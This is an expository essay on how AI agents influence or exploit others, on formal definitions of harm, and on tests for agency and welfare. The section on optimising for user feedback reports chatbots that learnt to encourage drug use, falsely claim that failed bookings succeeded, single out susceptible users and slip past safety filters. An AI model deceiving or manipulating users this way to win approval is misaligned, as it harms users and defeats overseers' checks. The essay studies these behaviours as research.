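$$\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^{*}(x_0,u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^{*}(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H),$$

where $R_R$ is the car's reward and $R_H$ the driver's estimated reward. For each candidate plan, the car computes the driver's best reply and scores the plan with that reply included. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains how this runs nearly in real time. The car calculates how a small change in its own path would alter the driver's, uses that to improve the plan, and replans at every step.

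Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 for merging ahead of a driver and 6 for merging behind. The driver loses 5 by braking hard, and each of them loses 100 in a crash. If the car expects the driver to hold a steady speed, it predicts that merging ahead would cause a crash, so it merges behind. If it has a model of the driver's reward, it predicts that the driver will brake to avoid the larger loss, so it merges ahead. The car uses the driver's loss of 5 only to predict the braking.

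In simulation, Sadigh and colleagues' car merged in front of people to slow them down and blocked two lanes to push a driver into a third. It also backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres, which came out of the optimisation. A user study suggested that they also work on real people. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues later found in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) that a car planning in this way was more efficient than one that treated the driver as an obstacle. Backing up at the intersection benefits the other driver, so steering someone's reactions need not disadvantage them.

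Of the cases here, this car comes closest to having an estimate of another agent's welfare. $R_H$ is a guess at what the driver wants, and on a preference-based account of welfare, getting what they want is at least part of the driver's welfare. The car gives that welfare no weight, but its manoeuvre depends on the estimate, because cutting in works only on a driver who wants to avoid a crash. A better model of what the driver will tolerate lets the car cut in closer.

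The estimate is limited, however. In a related simulation, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the car models a driver using only two features, preferred speed and preferred following distance. It provokes reactions to find out how fast the driver wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff, 23 metres per second in one example, the car brakes in front of the driver until the driver changes lane. A model with only these two features can't represent the driver's fear or a sick child in the back. It may also be wrong about a driver who isn't paying attention, and Sadigh warns that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learnt from data.

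*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) contrasts this self-interested car with ordinary drivers, who often slow down to let others in, and proposes a car that maximises the two vehicles' combined reward. Other researchers have proposed a courtesy term, which penalises the car for the inconvenience it causes.

### Users whose approval is the reward

The driver's braking helps the car towards a separate goal, but when a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the users' reaction is itself the goal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers adjusted the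 chatbot to make replies with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations.

The conversations covered four situations:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for a harmful impulse, such as taking drugs.
- In booking chats, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.
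- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political chats, users' questions gave away their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft, and it agreed with political views however extreme. It left the bad consequences out of its advice, which made users more likely to go ahead. In the booking chats, users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted the booking error, so it learnt to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

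Many of these users were unrealistically easy to please, and people who seek something like therapy from a chatbot may well prefer hard truths. So Williams and colleagues reran the therapy chats with most users rewarding good advice and only a few rewarding encouragement. Even when just 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learnt to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

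So small a minority is enough because a chatbot that can tell users apart can win the minority's approval without losing anyone else's. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of good advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs up, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that gives each group what it approves of gets all 100. The susceptible users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints, so apparently any cue that correlates with the ratings is enough.

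Williams and colleagues tried to train the behaviour away. Adding standard safety examples to each round had little effect on the therapy chats, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking chats it replaced the lies with more frequent attempts to talk users out of booking, which are harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often gave the harmful chatbots much the same scores as the original, and there was no difference when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

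Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbot on real users. They reply that deploying such a chatbot repeatedly would be costly and ethically doubtful, and that their argument needs only a small share of real users to reward bad replies. People do sometimes reward bad replies because they like flattery, rate a conversation before its consequences appear, or don't notice what the chatbot did. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which language models trained on human feedback learnt to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and programming questions. That study involved real people, though the stakes were lower. Model size doesn't seem to explain the chatbot result, since the same training made Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters more harmful. These findings don't show how common such users are or how strongly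 their ratings would influence a commercial product.

It is harder to determine what the chatbot represented than what the pricing programs did. Its replies varied with signs of who would approve of what, so it had some representation of users' behaviour. Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified encouraging the harmful act by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation, and it rarely stated a harmful motive outright. Written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces a reply, so this is weak evidence about what the chatbot represented. But it suggests a danger that is absent from the car example, where the estimate of the driver's reward stayed the same whatever the car gained by using it. If training on approval can also change how a learner describes someone's welfare, the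 learner may gradually come to describe whatever earns approval as good for that person.

### Opponents that adapt

Real drivers change how they react over time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that existing methods of influencing people work for the first few encounters and then become less effective. For example, after a car has merged in front of them several times, people may speed up to keep it out. The researchers built a planner that also estimates how the person's strategy will change in response to the robot's current actions. They tested it with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car. Over more than 25 encounters, it maintained its influence better than earlier methods.

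A planner of this kind steers how people adapt as well as how they react. Sagheb and colleagues count a change in someone's behaviour as influence only if it increases the robot's reward, so influence in their sense is a form of exploitation as defined here. They also warn that cars that keep cutting in may unintentionally teach human drivers to be more aggressive.

A result from game theory shows how much a player can extract from an opponent that adapts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. In the iterated version, the same players meet again and again. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player, X,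 can force a fixed relation between the long-run average scores:

$$s_X-1=\chi\,(s_Y-1).$$

Here $\chi$ is the extortion factor. If $\chi$ is 3, X's gain above the score for mutual defection is three times Y's, whatever Y does.

X does this with a rule that depends only on the previous round. For $\chi=3$, one such rule is to cooperate with probability 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if only Y defected, 7/26 if only X defected, and 0 if both defected. Press and Dyson derived such rules with determinants, but a shorter argument explains why they work:

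- In the long run, X's rate of cooperation settles down, so the changes in its probability of cooperating from one round to the next must average zero.
- After mutual cooperation, that probability changes from 1 to 11/13, a drop of 4/26. In the other three cases it changes by −13/26, +7/26 and 0.
- In every case the change equals $\frac{1}{26}\big[(x-1)-3(y-1)\big]$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' payoffs in the round just played. After mutual cooperation, for instance, it is $(2-6)/26$.
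- Since the changes average zero, so does the bracket, which means that $s_X-1=3(s_Y-1)$.

The long-run scores against three simple opponents are then as follows.

| How often Y cooperates | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

If Y adjusts its play to raise its own score, it moves down the table. Each gain for Y brings X a gain three times as large. In the last row, Y cooperates every time, although X defects in about 36 per cent of rounds. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that raised its score in small steps against an X with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, and in many others, the opponent ended with 1.59, the score it would get by always cooperating, while X got 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

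Press and Dyson call such an opponent an evolutionary player. It may be very good at raising its own score, but it doesn't consider that X has a strategy and might change it, so here the victim is the one that lacks a model of the other player. An opponent with a *theory of mind*, meaning that it attributes a strategy to X, can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that X will settle for a lower factor. This fails if X has fixed its rule and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch".

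X's rule consists of four probabilities and contains no representation of Y. But the rule's designer needs to know Y's payoffs to set up the relation. In this game a player's payoff stands in for its welfare, so the designer uses an accurate measure of Y's welfare to work out how little Y will accept. As the factor grows, X's best score approaches 4.33 but Y's approaches 1, which limits the exploitation because Y loses its reason to cooperate.

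X can also set Y's score directly, though not its own, to any value from 1 to 3 by choosing different probabilities. Press and Dyson point out that X could then reward Y for some arbitrary feature of its last 1,000 moves, and so train Y much as an animal trainer would.

Press and Dyson worked out the strategy mathematically, so their result does not show that a learner would find it, but a learner can have an incentive to do so. Suppose a program tries different rules against an opponent that learns, and scores each rule only after the opponent has adapted. An extortion factor of 3 earns it 3.73, whereas cooperating with a cooperator earns 3. If it instead scored the rules over the first few rounds, before a wary opponent had begun to cooperate, it would have no reason to prefer extortion. Sagheb and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning agents benefited from influencing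 how others learn.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) objects that extortion does not last in an evolving population. One reason is that extorters score poorly against each other. When two extorters with a factor of 3 meet, each enforces a gain three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They score 1 each, while two cooperators score 3 each. Extorters therefore do worse as they become common. Recognising one another would help them only until other strategies evolved to defeat the recognition.

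The objection is sound for populations in which successful strategies spread and meet copies of themselves. It applies much less to a learner that faces one fixed extorter, because the learner's score still rises every time it gives more away, and the extorter can profit without spreading.

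## What counts as harming another agent

In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that always cooperates with the extorter does better than if the extorter always defected, but worse than if the extorter always cooperated. Whether extortion harms the opponent therefore depends on the *baseline*, the alternative used for comparison.

Most philosophical definitions of harm rest on this kind of comparison. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an act harms someone if they are worse off than they would have been without it. Hanna's *Harm* (2015) defends a version that makes the comparison with the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, which is roughly the actual world without that event and with as few other changes as possible. *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a London School of Economics notice about a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh,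 describes counterfactual accounts as still dominant.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm as a setback to someone's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in, such as health or property. For criminal law, he counted only setbacks that also wrong the person. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery next door has suffered a setback, but nobody has wronged him. Defining harm as a setback doesn't specify what to compare the person's situation with. Feinberg compared it with how the person would otherwise have fared, and Rabenberg, in *Harm*, calls Feinberg's version of this counterfactual view influential.

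Other philosophers drop the comparison and define harm as putting someone in a bad state. Elizabeth Harman holds that causing a person pain, disease, disability or death harms them, however they would have fared otherwise. Seana Shiffrin, whose view Rabenberg discusses, takes a harm to be a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. These accounts suit injuries better than losses that still leave someone well off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point out in *Counterfactual harm* that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot has arguably harmed the winner, though owning half a jackpot is not a bad state.

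### A shared pool of batteries

Suppose a charging station holds ten batteries for anyone to use. Twelve delivery robots come during the day, and each takes a battery if one is left. Ruth arrives in the evening with her electric wheelchair running low, finds no batteries and can't get home.

If any of the ten robots that got a battery had left it, the eleventh would have taken it, and Ruth would have been no better off. So on the counterfactual account, none of the ten harmed her. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) repeats an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The heart attack surely harmed him, although he would have died anyway. Bradley thought such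 cases so damaging that he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions.

One reply is that the ten robots harmed Ruth together. If all ten had stayed away, the other two robots would have left eight batteries. That gives the fleet's owner a reason to change the program but doesn't give any single robot a reason to leave a battery behind.

The counterfactual account also has difficulty distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit someone. Suppose a robot carrying a spare battery drives past Ruth. She would have been better off if it had stopped and given her the battery, so on this account it harmed her, but most people would say it merely failed to help. If Ruth had ordered that battery and the robot kept it, most people would call that harm. The physical effects are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what she was entitled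 to expect.

Small harms from many learners can also go uncounted when each learner is assessed separately. Suppose that 1,000 robots each draw 0.1 per cent of the charge from Ruth's own battery, draining it completely, and that she needs 60 per cent to get home. If any one robot had not drawn charge, she would have had 0.1 per cent left and still been stuck, so no single robot made a difference to her journey. Measuring expected harm helps if the robots are uncertain how many others will draw charge. Suppose a robot considers every number of others from 0 to 999 equally likely. It will take Ruth below 60 per cent if exactly 400 others draw charge, which has a probability of one in a thousand. Its expected harm is therefore a thousandth of a lost journey, which is small, but a learner can weigh it against its own gain. If the robot knows that all the others will draw charge, its expected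 harm is zero.

The bad-state account seems to do better, since being stranded is bad whatever would have happened otherwise. But it applies only to robots that caused Ruth to be stranded, and we can't tell which robots those are without a definition of causing.

### Harm measured against a default action

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. They use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and background factors. Someone who knows the background factors in a particular case can calculate what would have happened under a different action by changing the action in the model and keeping those factors fixed.

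The baseline is a *default action*, $\bar a$, which need not be doing nothing. The affected person's preferences enter as a utility $U$, a number for how good each outcome is for them. If the agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $y^*$ runs over the outcomes the default action might have had. For each one, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would not have been better off, and weights it by that outcome's probability given what actually happened. To find an action's expected harm in advance, the agent averages $h$ over the action's possible outcomes.

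Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive, so an agent that only counts survivors has no reason to prefer one over the other. In the causal model, three independent traits determine a patient's outcome under each treatment. Half of patients can recover without treatment, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2.

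If the default is no treatment, and survival is worth 1 and death 0, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under the treatment but would have lived without it. For treatment 1 this is zero, because everyone who could recover alone still does. For treatment 2 it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the share of patients who could have recovered alone but are allergic. Expected benefit is the probability that a patient lives under the treatment but would have died without it, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for treatment 2.

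Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. They suggest maximising $U-\lambda h$ instead, where $\lambda$ is the agent's *harm aversion*. An agent with any $\lambda$ above zero prefers treatment 1.

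Penalizing a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1 is a simpler way to get the same result, but it fails if the treatments swap roles. Suppose that in another population treatment 1 causes the fatal allergy and treatment 2 sometimes has no effect. Both still save 80 patients in 100. The agent still chooses treatment 1, which now kills patients who would have recovered.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Rewards in standard reinforcement learning are factual. An action is needlessly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action,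 even if the agent retrains. The proof assumes that there are at least two alternatives to the default action and that the person's preferences depend partly on outcomes, not just on the agent's action.

The theorem shows that a bad change exists for every such objective, but not that one is likely. The harm-averse agent also needs the correct causal model of the new population to avoid the problem, and it can't get that model from outcome data alone.

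Harm aversion also has to be strong enough. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the certain $10, because its penalty includes market swings that would have happened anyway. A harm-averse assistant chooses it if $\lambda$ is above about 12, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

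Reducing harm does not always require giving up much benefit. Using trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent. Harm here means worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug, so the calculation excludes side effects.

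### Harm measured against a default utility

Beckers and colleagues argue that the counterfactual account fails on preemption because it uses too simple a test of causation. That is the *but-for* test, on which an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. They use *actual causation* instead, which allows some other facts to stay as they really were while the act changes. On their definition, an act harms someone if

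- the outcome has a lower utility for that person than a default utility, $d$, and
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The act caused the outcome if both happened and switching to the alternative act, while holding some (possibly empty) set of other variables at their actual values, would lead to the better outcome. A further clause removes irrelevant parts of the cause.

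In the ten-batteries case, the eleventh and twelfth robots took nothing. If the first robot had left its battery and those two had still taken nothing, Ruth would have found one. So the first robot caused her to go without a battery, as did each of the other nine. If the default is the utility of getting home, all ten harmed her. Someone who thinks that nobody has a claim on a shared pool could instead set the default at the utility of finding the pool empty, and then none of the ten harmed her.

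Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility in choosing the default as an advantage. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one. The act and its effects are the same in both places, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they expect reasonable people to disagree about it sometimes.

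Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\},$$

where $u(o)$ is the utility of the actual outcome and $u(o')$ that of the best outcome the act prevented. Suppose that the customary tip is $20, but a diner has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm is the value of $4 to the waiter, not $19, because $20 was never possible.

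In the battery example, if getting home is worth 1 to Ruth and being stuck is worth 0, the formula assigns each of the ten robots a harm of 1, for a total of ten times what she lost. A designer can use the formula to identify each robot that took part, but penalizing every robot for the full amount would count the same loss ten times.

Adding up harms to different people is also difficult. If a moderate headache does any harm, enough headaches add up to more harm than one early death, which many people find hard to accept. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty whenever an identifiable group, which may be very small, suffers more than the average by a set margin. Their calculation can also weight probabilities as people do, which can mean treating a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash as zero. That seems dangerous in a system that makes the same decision millions of times. Over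 five million trips, that risk amounts to about five expected deaths, and the total would include none of them. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policy-makers have to consider how people ought to treat such risks as well as how they do.

### Where the definitions disagree

For every 100 patients in the example of the two treatments, the two definitions give these results.

| Choice | Deaths | Harmed (default action: no treatment) | Harmed (default utility: survival) |
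|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues compare each choice with all the others. Of the 20 patients who die under treatment 1, 16 count as harmed because treatment 2 would have saved them. All 20 who die under treatment 2 count as harmed because the treatment kills them before the disease can. Of the 50 who die with no treatment, 46 count as harmed because, in the same causal model, they would have lived under one treatment or the other.

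They object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which would make neglect preferable to treatment 2. An agent that only minimises harm would indeed prefer neglect, but Richens and colleagues don't recommend such an agent. An agent that maximises $U-\lambda h$ scores 0.5 for no treatment and $0.8-0.1\lambda$ for treatment 2, so it withholds treatment 2 only if $\lambda$ is above 3. The objection still has some force, because Richens and colleagues use $\lambda$ values of 10 and 100 in the drug study. They also reply that the default can vary. If the guidelines require treatment 1, then treatment 1 is the natural default, and a doctor who withholds it does harm.

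They object in turn that the rival definition finds harm in too many places. It counts 16 of the deaths under treatment 1 as harms, although the treatment leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. They add a case in which an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to rescue him, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But the first sniper didn't in fact fire, and actual causation allows that fact to be held fixed, in which case the rescue succeeds. The officer therefore counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved. This is the wrong result, although holding facts fixed gives the right one for the ten robots.

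To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues offer a version of their formula that excludes effects along chosen causal paths. On this version, the first robot harmed Ruth if we exclude its effect on what the other robots do, but not if we include that effect. They regard these as separate questions about direct and total harm. Beckers and colleagues reply that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get the answer they want. That objection is fair, but choosing a default utility gives the modeller much the same freedom.

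Judgments of harm also depend on which actions were available to the agent. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him more, so they call this harm but not *strict harm*, which requires that the alternative would not have been worse. Bob says that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he's right, and alerting him counts as one of the car's options, the car strictly harmed him. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, a philosophy paper, argues that the situation determines which alternatives are relevant.

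The version with a default action is easier for a learner to use when choosing what to do next, because deciding whether an act was an actual cause can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to be small, but exhaustive checking can't handle even the drug study, which has a continuous range of doses. Actual causation is more informative for an investigator working out afterwards which of the robots left Ruth stranded.

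### Baselines that move

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a problem that arises with more than two options. Their invented example concerns latent tuberculosis, with outcomes on a scale from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects):

- Without treatment, a sixth of patients end at 1 and the rest at 4.
- With strong antibiotics, half end at 2 and half at 5.
- With weak antibiotics, five-sixths end at 3 and the rest at 6.

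The average is 3.5 each time. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A clinic that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than they were with no treatment.

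The circle depends on comparing each treatment with whatever the clinic does at the time. If the default action stays the same, each treatment has a single expected harm, so the treatments can't rank in a circle. The example is therefore a stronger objection to letting a learner's baseline follow its latest behaviour than to measuring harm counterfactually in general.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer an *interventionist* definition, on which a treatment is harmful if it lowers average utility. This definition never ranks treatments in a circle, and an ordinary trial can measure harm defined this way. But it rates the two treatments with the 80 per cent survival rate as equally harmful, even though treatment 2 unnecessarily kills ten patients.

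*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for those patients with two measures. When one action does better on average than another, the *harm rate* is the share of individuals in a given state who nevertheless do worse under the first action, and the *harm value* is the expected size of their loss. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 has a harm rate of 10 per cent and treatment 1 has a rate of zero.

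### What a learner would need

An investigator can use these definitions to judge whether a robot harmed another agent, even if the robot has no concept of harm. But a robot needs a causal model, a baseline and an estimate of the other agent's utility to apply the definitions itself and so avoid harm.

An agent may not be able to learn the causal model from experience alone. A trial shows how many patients die under each treatment, but no patient can be observed both with and without a treatment. Suppose an agent knows only that 50 per cent of patients die untreated and 20 per cent die under each of two treatments. Each treatment could be killing anywhere from zero to 20 per cent of patients who would have survived without it. More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether one treatment harms more patients than the other, so the agent has to know or assume something about how the treatments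 work. The interventionist definition requires less knowledge because it uses only averages.

The model also has to be accurate. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an agent's expected harm in terms of the agent's own internal model. By that measure, a delivery robot that wrongly believes the station refills every hour expects to do no harm by taking the last battery. If chance governs the physical world, there may also be no definite fact about what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) argues that, on the standard approach to counterfactuals, this leaves the value of any event indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. A learner can average over the possibilities, as the formula with the default action does, but the resulting expectation doesn't establish what the act did.

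None of the formulas specifies a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether an outcome counts as harm. For example, buyers who pay the prices set by the pricing programs are worse off than they would be at the competitive price but better off than at the monopoly price. Penalties for side effects require a similar choice.

Estimating utility requires deciding whose utility to include. Richens and colleagues write their formula for a single "user" whose preferences the model already contains, and the version for groups in *Quantifying Harm* starts from a list of the agents concerned. Ruth doesn't use the delivery service, so harm to her is counted only if somebody has put her on the list.

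## Which things have welfare and which are only tools

A designer can list Ruth by name, but a delivery robot also meets strangers, dogs, parked cars and other robots that nobody listed. It has to identify which of them can be harmed before it can spare them. Computer scientists have developed ways to detect *agency*, the pursuit of goals, but the robot needs to detect welfare, which is different.

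| | Can fare well or badly | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals | adult human | chess program |
| Pursues few or none | newborn kitten | rock |

A chess program pursues its goal effectively, but hardly anyone thinks that losing is bad for it. A newborn kitten can be cold, hungry or in pain, yet it does little about this except cry and crawl towards warmth. A robot that spared only effective goal-seekers would avoid thwarting the chess program but treat the kitten as an object.

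### Two tests for agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people explain some things by physical causes and others by beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this distinction into a calculation. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics is the better description. The network inside AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts its moves quite well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a rule (heat when the room is cold) and a goal (keep the room near the set temperature) describe it about equally simply.

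In the calculation, an observer watches what goes into a system and what it does. One set of candidate descriptions treats the system as a *device* with fixed responses, and the other treats it as an *agent* maximising some reward. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that these two sets give to the observed behaviour, and the observer starts out undecided, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

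Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional wrong moves. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability was about 99.9 per cent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device was an even poorer explanation of that route than an agent.

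In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that judging a system only by what it does can lead us to mistake luck for purpose. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as something that was trying to stop it. They propose that a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this test, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

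The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, but the floor is icy and the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. The mouse counts as an agent if it switches to going left.

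A further experiment can reveal the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The two tests can give different results. If somebody converted a heater to cool the room, its thermostat would keep switching it on, so the thermostat isn't an agent by the second test. A trained program with frozen parameters isn't one either. But the thermostat together with its designers would adapt, and so would the program together with its training, so Kenton and colleagues count those larger systems as agents. AlphaGo's frozen network is an agent by the first test, but by the second only if its training counts as part of it.

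### Why neither test detects welfare

Neither test measures welfare. The agent descriptions in the first test, including the triangle's, contain a "utility function", but this is only the target that best predicts the system's movements. A live mouse and a mechanical mouse built to relearn where the cheese is would pass the second test in the same way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts a version of this definition, calls it functional rather than phenomenal because it concerns what a system does, not what, if anything, it experiences.

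The tests can also miss a being that has welfare. A cat asleep in a doorway stays put whatever is in front of it, so assuming a fixed response predicts its behavior perfectly, and moving its food doesn't change that behavior until it wakes.

Finding that a system has a goal may not show that it has welfare, even on a preference-based account of welfare. Kenton and colleagues give a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit as an example of an agent, but few people would say that a firm fares well or badly in the sense that matters here. Someone who defends the preference-based account would probably have to say that only some goals are real preferences, and neither test separates those from other goals.

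Counting the agents in a system doesn't establish how many things in it have welfare. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for identifying agents groups all decisions that serve the same goal, so it counts a person and a robot assistant with a shared goal as one agent, which they acknowledge is a mistake. It counts a common type of learning program, in which one part chooses actions and another rates them, as two agents, or as one if the program is described in less detail. The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If a robot's model records when the cat is at its water bowl but not when it drinks, the procedure will identify being at the bowl as something the cat values for its own sake.

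Detecting goals is still useful. If a robot has another reason to treat a cat as having welfare, detecting the cat's goals will help it estimate how the cat is faring.

### Subagents

A *subagent* is a language model that does part of a job for another program, often a second language model. People use subagents as tools, but researchers disagree about whether they could also have welfare. Long and others argued in 2024 that AI systems might soon be conscious or have a robust form of agency, and that either could be enough for welfare. Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, and Aru and others argue that language models lack the features of the brain associated with it. Cassel and colleagues, who summarise the dispute, think the evidence doesn't settle it. It is also uncertain what exactly would have the welfare. They treat the character that a model plays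 in one conversation as the candidate, but it could instead be the whole model, or the brief computation that produces a single fragment of text.

Their experiments examine how much *welfare regard*, or consideration of another's welfare for its own sake, models show each other in the meantime. They tested five language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings, five of which appear here with each model's percentage.

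| Role and measure | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: comforts a subagent that a reviewer insults | 69 | 16 | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| Coworker: share of own computing jobs given up | 19 | 23 | 16 | 34 | 18 |
| Coworker: gives away software-testing capacity | 36 | 95 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Coworker: gives away purchasing funds | 26 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Monitor: intervenes when a subagent is insulted | 68 | 24 | 62 | 97 | 56 |

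In one of the remaining two settings, the model was a peer that saw another agent struggling with a proof on a shared forum. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the model offered support in 14 per cent of these sessions, compared with 43 per cent when it managed the struggling agent. In the other setting, the model was a researcher that had to build experiments that might be bad for the model under study, such as rigged tasks meant to provoke signs of distress. Claude took a protective step in 56 per cent of cases, often by giving the subject a way to quit. GPT did so in 36 per cent, Kimi in 20 per cent and Gemini rarely.

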